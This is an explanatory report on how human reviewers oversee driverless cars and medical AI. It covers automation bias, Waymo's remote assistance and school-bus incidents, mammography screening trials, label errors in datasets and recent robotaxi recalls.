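Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999) measured automation bias (over-reliance on a machine's output) in students monitoring instruments during a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that flagged events needing a response. They caught 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without the aid caught 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. A driver faces the first kind of failure when the car does not respond to a pedestrian, and a reviewer faces the second when the screen shows a wrong label.

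People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, even without a machine's advice. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, roughly as airport staff look for weapons in X-ray images of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

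Psychologists have argued about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect nearly vanished when people could take back an answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder pictures, and people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer to the ordinary work of a US hospital, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a test set in which half had cancer.

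Confident errors on the road are much rarer than any of these targets. In the earlier estimate, which used invented inputs, a fleet that drives a combined 24,000 miles an hour makes one dangerous error every five weeks, or one in about 20 million miles. Someone who supervised such a car for 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every 1,700 years. No experiment shows how well people watch for something that rare. Bainbridge's argument implies that drivers get less practice as the car improves.

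### How remote assistance works

A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat, so companies employ people who can advise it from a distance. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the job at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver. Waymo's letter to the same US senator describes the process in more detail:

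1. The car meets something ambiguous, and its software sends a question to the remote staff. Waymo says that a car may ask even when it could confidently go on.
2. The system passes the question to a free agent who is certified for that kind of request. The agent has not been watching the car until then.
3. The agent looks at what the car sends and replies, for example with a fact about the scene or a path around an obstacle.
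4. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime. Waymo says that it settles the vast majority of questions on its own before an agent replies.
5. If a reply does arrive first, the software can use it or reject it, and the agent goes back to the pool.

Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned actions.

The car must first request help, and this step is the weak point because a confident error may not trigger a request. Waymo says its cars sometimes request help even when confident, so they may use better triggers than low confidence, such as a conflict between sensors or any scene with a school bus. The company has not published its list of triggers.

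Remote staff also can't help in an emergency. Waymo's average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds", and a car at 45 mph travels 100 metres in five seconds. Waymo agrees that its agents are not there to avoid collisions. In Waymo's account of a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Hard braking slows a car by that much in about two-thirds of a second, which is too short for a remote agent to read a question about what is happening.

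### The Senate inquiry

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, comes from his office rather than a committee, and it argues for regulation. Its most important finding is that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

Waymo argued that the raw number would not be very informative, because its cars resolve most questions themselves and request help less often per mile than they used to. This is partly fair, but to know how often bad advice reaches a car, an outsider needs the number of answers and the share that are wrong. Waymo treats its detailed assistance figures and individual incident records as confidential.

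The companies were more open about delay. These are the one-way transmission times in the report, with the distance a car covers in that time at 45 mph:

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 2 to 3 m, 10 m at worst |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | 3 m |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | 5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 4 m |
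| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | 6 m and 2 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 7 m |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | |

Markey's office emphasizes these differences and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote advice. When a car has stopped to request advice, a tenth of a second matters little compared with the seconds a person spends looking and thinking. Delay matters more for Tesla, whose staff can steer a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

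Staffing may matter more than delay. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each question took ten seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer about 25,000 questions an hour. That would cover 2% of the 1.2 million objects that the fleet in the earlier estimate encounters in an hour. Most labels must therefore go unreviewed, wherever the company sets its threshold.

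About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules, retrains every agent every six months and keeps the most complex tasks for staff in the US. It judges agents on "correctness and handling time", which rewards accuracy but also speed. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain. Shifts run to about nine hours at Waymo and twelve at Aurora, while Tesla's staff spend about seven and a half hours at their screens.

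All seven autonomous-vehicle companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote helpers. His office doubts this because of a case involving a school bus in Austin, Texas. The office has urged federal safety officials to investigate the industry's practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

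### California's rules

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which the California State Assembly (2026) calls the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless cars in 2018. The rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

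Since 1 July, police in California can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond (Inside Global Tech). Companies must answer calls from police and other emergency officials within 30 seconds and let officials at the scene talk to remote staff (Particle News, *California lets police cite AV manufacturers for driverless car violations*). They face penalties if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The DMV has barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, 2026, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

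The 30-second deadline covers calls from officials, so it doesn't require agents to answer a car's query quickly or correctly. The notices may help more because they create a record of violations that doesn't depend on the company.

### School buses in Austin

In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, since children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October and considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

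The Austin school district discovered that Waymo cars were passing its school buses only when news from Atlanta prompted it to review video from the buses' stop-arm cameras. The video showed that the cars had been doing this since the first week of classes in August. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes the district's assistant police chief, who said that no bus driver had reported it.

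Waymo assured Austin ISD on 5 November that software updates were in place. Two weeks later, the district's lawyers replied in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that they had counted 19 violations, five of them after that assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so some of the five cars may not have had it yet. The lawyers also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for about eight hours each day, around the start and end of school, and Waymo refused.

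Waymo then recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), doesn't involve a wrong label:

1. The software is designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, a group that includes school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. After that change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus.
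4. It then drove on to clear the way, with the bus's stop arm still out.

A second classifier would also have identified the bus correctly. The explanation may also be incomplete. Waymo wrote that most of the fleet got the August release only in mid-September, so that release can't easily explain violations in the first week of classes.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. But the school district told Fox Business in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. The district also lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. An official says in School Transportation News' *Waymo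 Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that "another two or three violations" followed.

### A correct stop and a wrong answer

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the next incident, which involved a person. It happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, on a five-lane street in Austin, in daylight and clear weather.

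1. A school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane next to it.
4. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth human driver passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road.
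6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a human driver behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car had correctly stopped before it sent its question, and it drove on after a person gave it wrong information. The account doesn't establish whether, without an answer, the car would have waited for the bus or driven on anyway, as other cars had in the autumn.

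The Markey report's two main concerns, overseas agents and delay, don't explain the mistake very well. The agent worked in Michigan, and a delay of 150 milliseconds could not have hidden signals that stayed on throughout. Automation bias doesn't fit, since the question suggested a school bus and the agent rejected the suggestion. Sterz and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which people trust a system too little and overrule it when it is right. The agent may also have had a poor image or been in a hurry. The question was also badly worded, because "No" could mean either that there was no school bus or that its signals were off.

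The larger fault is that one answer was enough to release the car. Suppose the car's sensor data indicated a 95% chance of active signals, and agents give a wrong answer 2% of the time (both figures are invented). The odds of active signals start at 19 to 1, and a "No" divides them by 49, which still leaves a 28% chance that children are getting on or off. That is far too high for the car to drive past. A second "No" from someone who judged the scene independently would bring it below 1%. The EU's AI Act requires two such confirmations for biometric matches, and a car that has already stopped can wait for them. A single "Yes" could safely keep the car stopped.

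Two days later, a Waymo car passed another Austin bus, which was on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB added a further incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). The investigation was still open in November 2026. The agency has not named a probable cause for any of the incidents, but it intends to issue safety recommendations.

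NHTSA closed its first investigation and on 6 November 2026 opened another, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because Waymo replaced the faulty release after less than three months, nearly a year has passed since then, and the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled over the winter. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't work out the rate.

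Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Bot Mutiny quotes this claim in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) but could not check it. Part of that time was summer holiday, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it.

### Mammograms, where there is time

Breast cancer screening offers the best conditions for human review. The image is still, a radiologist can look at it for as long as necessary, and a doubtful case leads to more tests, whereas in driving it could lead to a crash.

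The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half of the women, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on high-risk images the software also marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this group needed 44% fewer readings and had 338 cancers detected, compared with 262 in the group with ordinary double reading.

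Finding more cancers could simply mean finding harmless ones, so the trial's main test was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These include cancers that the screening missed, which makes them the nearest thing in medicine to a count of silent errors. Gommers and colleagues published the result in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
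|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the trial was designed to test whether the new arrangement was no worse, and it showed this. The new arrangement also took far less work. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, including those that the AI scored as low risk. Seventy people could not review every image from a fleet of cars in the same way.

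MASAI compared a team of people and AI with people alone, so it doesn't reveal how often radiologists corrected the AI when it was wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested exactly that in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten practice cases with correct ratings, the researchers made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the next 40. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

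| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These specialists had no deadline, yet even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Nobody's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual. On the other hand, almost a third of the suggestions were wrong. A good system would make mistakes much less often, and the prevalence effect suggests that radiologists would then be even less ready for them.

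The two studies are compatible. If an AI system is usually right, people who rely on it will do well on average, and MASAI measured the average. Relying on the system does harm in the few cases when it is wrong, which are the ones a reviewer is there to catch. A company could therefore report truthfully that its cars do better with human help while its reviewers let most of the confident errors through.

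Withholding the AI's answer until the person has made a judgement can reduce this problem. In PRAIM, a study of more than 460,000 women in Germany, one part of the software worked this way. If the radiologist called a mammogram normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert suggesting a second look. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) attribute the detection of about 200 cancers to these alerts. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, but the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. The alert works because the radiologist first makes a separate judgement, which isn't possible after seeing the AI's answer.

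### Bringing those conditions to the road

A remote agent could work in the same order. The car would send the picture with a neutral question, such as "What is the yellow vehicle doing?", and compare the answer with its own label. An agent who can't tell should be able to say so. If the answer and the label conflict, the car should take the more cautious option while a second person looks.

Stopping to ask a person for help only works where the car can wait safely. A car that has stopped for a bus on a city street can wait for a minute, though it delays the drivers behind it. A car approaching a pedestrian at 45 mph has about five seconds, and stopping in a freeway lane is unsafe. For a driver in the car, the most useful change may be a warning that is triggered by more than low confidence. In Tempe, Uber's software changed its label for the pedestrian several times in the last five seconds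 before the crash. A chime at the first change would have prompted the driver to take over, and people take 2.7 seconds on average to respond to such a prompt.

The system also needs a way to choose which cases a person reviews. MASAI sent every picture to a person, and PRAIM's alert relied on a conflict. A car that requests human review only when its own classifier is unsure does neither, so its confident errors aren't reviewed. If people also checked a small random sample of confident labels, the company would learn how common confident errors are, but too late to correct them on the road.

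Reviewers also need practice with rare cases. Airports deal with the prevalence effect by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures their staff check. Waymo already trains agents on recordings of real events, and it could mix recordings into their live work for which it knows the correct answer and the agent doesn't. This would keep agents alert and measure their accuracy. To show with 95% confidence that agents get fewer than one in 1,000 school bus questions wrong, the company would need them to answer about 3,000 planted recordings without a mistake. At ten seconds each, these would take a little over eight hours in total, spread across the whole staff.

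## Whether review before and after driving removes the errors

A reviewer can spend an hour on a recording of a scene that a driver had two seconds to judge, and one correction can reach every car in the fleet. But the review comes too late to protect anyone the error endangered the first time, so its value depends on whether the same error happens again.

### The correction loop

Companies differ in the details, but the loop usually has six steps:

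1. Logging: the car records its sensor data, the labels it gave and what it did. A fleet produces far more than anyone could watch.
2. Selection: software picks scenes for people to examine. Typical triggers are low confidence, a conflict between models or sensors, hard braking, and complaints from riders or police.
3. Labelling: people give the objects in those scenes their right labels.
4. Retraining: engineers add the scenes to the training data and train a new version.
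5. Testing: they run the new version on old failures and on ordinary scenes, because a change that cures one error can cause another.
6. Release: the new version goes out to the fleet, and the logging starts again.

Retraining can probably correct the error in the bicycle example if somebody finds and correctly labels enough pictures of people pushing bicycles. Finding them is hard because every trigger in the second step needs some sign of trouble. The classifier was confident, and a second model may have given the same label. If the person waited at the kerb, there was no reason for the car to brake or for anyone to complain. The tests in the fifth step have the same gap, since a collection of old failures includes only those that somebody found.

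### What the triggers leave out

In the earlier estimate, which uses invented figures, the fleet meets 1.2 million objects an hour and mislabels 120 of them, and its checks miss 1.2 of those errors. Suppose the selection software uses the same signals as the checks and flags 1% of all objects, and a person needs ten seconds to judge each flagged object.

| | Flagged objects | All other objects |
|---|---|---|
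| Objects per hour | 12,000 | 1,188,000 |
| Wrong labels among them | 118.8 | 1.2 |
| Objects to review for each error found | 101 | 990,000 |
| Working time for each error found | 17 minutes | 2,750 hours |

A sensible manager would assign the reviewers to the flagged objects. If retraining then halves the errors among them, the total falls from 120 an hour to about 61, and the company's charts will show a large improvement. The silent errors, which led to the dangerous manoeuvres in the estimate, may still occur 1.2 times an hour. Retraining could reduce them too, if the flagged scenes include similar people whom the classifier labelled with low confidence, but the company couldn't tell from its charts whether this had happened.

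Random audits of unflagged objects are the only way to measure the silent error rate without bias, and the table shows how much work they take. Engineers can reduce this work by sampling where an error would matter most, such as small moving objects close to the car's path. If 1% of the unflagged objects contained 90% of the silent errors, and engineers guessed correctly which 1% to sample, a reviewer would find an error about every 31 hours instead of every 2,750.

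After a drive, software can use later frames of an object to correct earlier labels without a person's help. A car may label a distant shape "vehicle" at 80 metres and "pedestrian" at 15, and the closer view is usually the better one. Software can also compare the path that the car predicted with the path that the object took. In Tempe, Uber's software never produced the label "pedestrian", but the object moved sideways across two lanes at walking pace, which showed that the label "vehicle" was wrong. Both methods work less well for an object that keeps the same wrong label until the car has passed it and does nothing unexpected.

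Reports from outside the company don't depend on its software. In the school bus recall, which did not end the incidents, NHTSA recorded that Waymo's field monitoring had identified the first event, whereas the Austin school district found its cases on its own buses' cameras. But outsiders can report only what they see, so they miss wrong labels that don't lead to odd behaviour.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

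The loop also relies on reviewers to supply the right labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten popular collections of pictures, text and sound, including ImageNet. They looked at the data on which researchers score their models, which most people treat as an answer key. Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they let a model narrow the search:

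1. The model assigned each picture a probability for every class.
2. A statistical method used these probabilities to estimate how many labels were wrong, and flagged the pictures on which the model most strongly preferred another label. In ImageNet's validation set it flagged 5,440 of 50,000.
3. Five paid online workers looked at each flagged picture and chose the given label, the model's label, both or neither.
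4. If fewer than three of the five supported the given label, the researchers counted it as an error.

By this test, 2,916 of the ImageNet labels (5.8%) were wrong. Only about half had a clear replacement. A majority of workers chose the model's label for 1,428 pictures, both labels for 597 and neither for 293. The workers reached no majority on the other 598. The average error rate across the ten collections was at least 3.3%.

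These figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the pictures the model didn't flag. If the original annotator and the model made the same mistake, the wrong label stayed in the dataset.

Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) had experts examine the mistakes that top models still made on ImageNet, and the experts judged many of the answers counted as wrong to be acceptable. Both audits are several years old, but in the newer check that Wei and colleagues drew on in 2026, annotators still rejected the original label for about one picture in ten.

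Wrong labels matter most for confident errors. Gogulapati's network made 8 apparent errors among its 5,000 most confident predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set. Northcutt and colleagues found 54 wrong labels among that set's 10,000 images, so the network may have been right in some of those 8 cases. If a classifier erred on one object in 10,000 and was scored against labels as inaccurate as CIFAR-10's, most of its apparent errors would come from wrong labels. Someone should therefore recheck a confident error before engineers retrain on it.

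Larger networks also reproduced the bad labels more often. On the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, they scored higher than smaller ones against the original labels and lower against the corrected ones, although correcting the labels did not change the models' ranking on the whole test set. The correction loop could have the same problem. If a company's reviewers habitually label people pushing bicycles "cyclist", a powerful network will learn to do the same and will pass a test labelled by those reviewers.

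### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a new version goes through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which drops to 5% when $pn = -\ln 0.05$, or about 3. A company can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below $3/n$. The same rule lies behind the three million accepted labels and the 3,000 planted recordings mentioned earlier.

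*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) gives two sample targets for a car's perception software: at most one false classification in ten hours, and at most one undesired event per million kilometres. The table also includes the two failure rates from the earlier example of Mobileye's argument, and one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on American roads.

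| Rate to rule out | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| One false classification in 10 hours | 30 hours |
| One critical miss in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours |
| One undesired event per million km | 3 million km |
| One death per 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| One critical miss in 100 million hours | 300 million hours |

Waymo's whole fleet drives 3 million kilometres in a little over three days. Twenty test cars averaging 30 mph around the clock would need more than four months to cover that distance. A company with a large fleet therefore learns about rare errors much faster after release, when the public is already exposed to them, than before it.

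Even that fleet would take about 75 weeks to drive 300 million miles, and a single death in that time would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. Strictly, the count also restarts with each new version. If a company replaced its software every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles, and driving that far without a death would rule out only rates above 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles. So the company has to assume that the new version is much like the old one. That assumption is often reasonable, but Waymo blamed a single release for its cars' behaviour around school buses.

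The rule also requires someone to notice every failure. People notice deaths, but they may miss silent errors. If they notice only one silent error in 100, the bound on silent errors rises from $3/n$ to $300/n$. The trials must also be independent, and ten cars that pass the same roadworks on the same night provide little more evidence than one car.

### What the safety standards ask for

The older standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken chip or a bug. A classifier that labels a pedestrian "vehicle" may have no fault in this sense, since every part is working as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a system isn't good enough for the situation, as when a sensor can't detect an obstacle in a certain light. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip company Qualcomm, describe what it asks of a developer:

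- Identify the hazard and trace it back to the conditions that trigger it.
- Set a limit on the remaining risk, for example that the system must be no more dangerous than a competent human driver.
- Turn that limit into measurable targets for each kind of scene, and test them in simulation, on a track or on the road.

Their main complaint is that companies exempt too much software from this work. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. A low rating requires only ordinary quality management. In their example, a Level 2 car on a road beside a motorway wrongly locates itself on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, which the driver accepts. The hazard is rated low, partly because the situation is rare and the driver is still responsible. ISO 21448 still requires further assessment,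 because the error could seriously injure someone and a driver might not be able to correct it. The experiments on driver supervision support them on this point.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds rules for software that learns from data. Developers have to link each safety requirement to a requirement on the training data, and each data requirement back to its purpose. Someone would have to write down, for example, how many pictures of people pushing bicycles the data should contain. Developers also have to monitor the system in use and have any changed version approved again before releasing it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The developer keeps the safety case up to date as experience with the product accumulates.

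These demands are sensible, but they mostly add documentation to the correction loop and don't remove its blind spot. In Abbaspour and colleagues' example, the car alerts the driver and slows down if its confidence that it is on a permitted road falls below 0.80. If testing reveals too much risk, the engineers might raise that threshold to 0.85. A mistake made with 99.7% confidence would pass either threshold. The target of one false classification in ten hours is also less strict than it looks, because it allows a fleet of 3,000 cars to make 300 an hour.

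### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo went through the full cycle of review before and after driving for one problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, covers the events up to June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) cover the autumn.

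| Date | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June decided on a recall |
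| 16 to 29 June | | Updated the software; freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight events in closed lanes | |
| 9 November | Three more | Stopped freeway rides after California's ban, and on 19 November filed a second recall |

By Waymo's account, the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs, which is a perception error. The cause of the Bay Area events is less clear. Waymo wrote that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. A car that recognises the cones and drives between them anyway has a planning problem, which better labels won't fix. To address both causes, the June update improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help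 a car that had entered a zone.

Waymo didn't explain how it first learned of the events. Its safety committee met the day after the five events of 19 April and again the day after the Bay Area events, so reports of those events reached it within a day. But the committee didn't take up the single event of 11 April until 20 April, after five more had happened. Some reports may have come from passengers. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to a video about a Bay Area couple who said that their Waymo had sped through a construction zone.

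The fix did not eliminate the hazard as a whole. There were 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. We can't tell from these counts whether the rate per mile fell, because the fleet grew and Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage for the two periods. The events also came in clusters. The 13 in spring happened on three days, so they may reflect only a few independent failures. Waymo attributes the November recall to "unusual circumstances" without saying whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or misjudged what to do about them, so the autumn fault may be a new one.

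Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the autumn. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, and its cars are staying off freeways in the meantime. This restriction is close to what Koopman proposed for school buses. Unlike a software fix, it works even if nobody has understood the error.

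### An officer out of sight and a flooded lane

Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If so, the car recognized the signal correctly but failed to keep acting on it. Uber's software similarly discarded a pedestrian's history whenever her label changed. A better classifier would not have helped while the officer was hidden. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, and a month is too short to judge the result.

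A recall from May is an even clearer case of a correct detection followed by a wrong response. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane they could not safely cross, and slow down without stopping. Reviewers who looked only for wrong labels would not have flagged that scene.

### Zoox and the smoke

Zoox's recall in July did involve perception. Zoox wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. On 20 June, an empty Zoox car came to a smoke-filled fire scene that had no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it back out, and nobody was hurt. The incident happened in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one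 drove into heavy smoke*.

This error was easy to find. The car had braked hard, needed remote help and got in the way of firefighters, and Zoox was legally required to report the event to NHTSA, which it did five days later. Zoox then searched its records for similar events and found none. It updated all 105 cars on 15 July, less than four weeks after the event.

It will take longer to establish whether that fix works. The recalled software had been on the road since 23 April, so the event came after 58 days. If that interval was typical, the $3/n$ rule requires three times as long, or 174 days, without a repeat before Zoox could say with 95% confidence that the new software does better. Even if no Zoox car has driven into smoke since 15 July, that period lasts until 5 January 2027. The calculation also assumes that the fleet drives as much as before and meets as many fires, and the typical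 interval is a guess from a single event.

The evidence for an earlier Zoox fix is better. NHTSA had investigated the company's cars for braking hard unnecessarily, and Zoox finished updating them by 7 November 2024. The agency closed the case partly because Zoox's data showed that the update had resolved the problem. The data came from Zoox, but hard braking is unusually easy to count because the car logs each case. A drop in logged cases is therefore good evidence that the braking has become rarer. To get similar evidence about silent errors, a company would need people to check random samples of confident labels before and after the fix.
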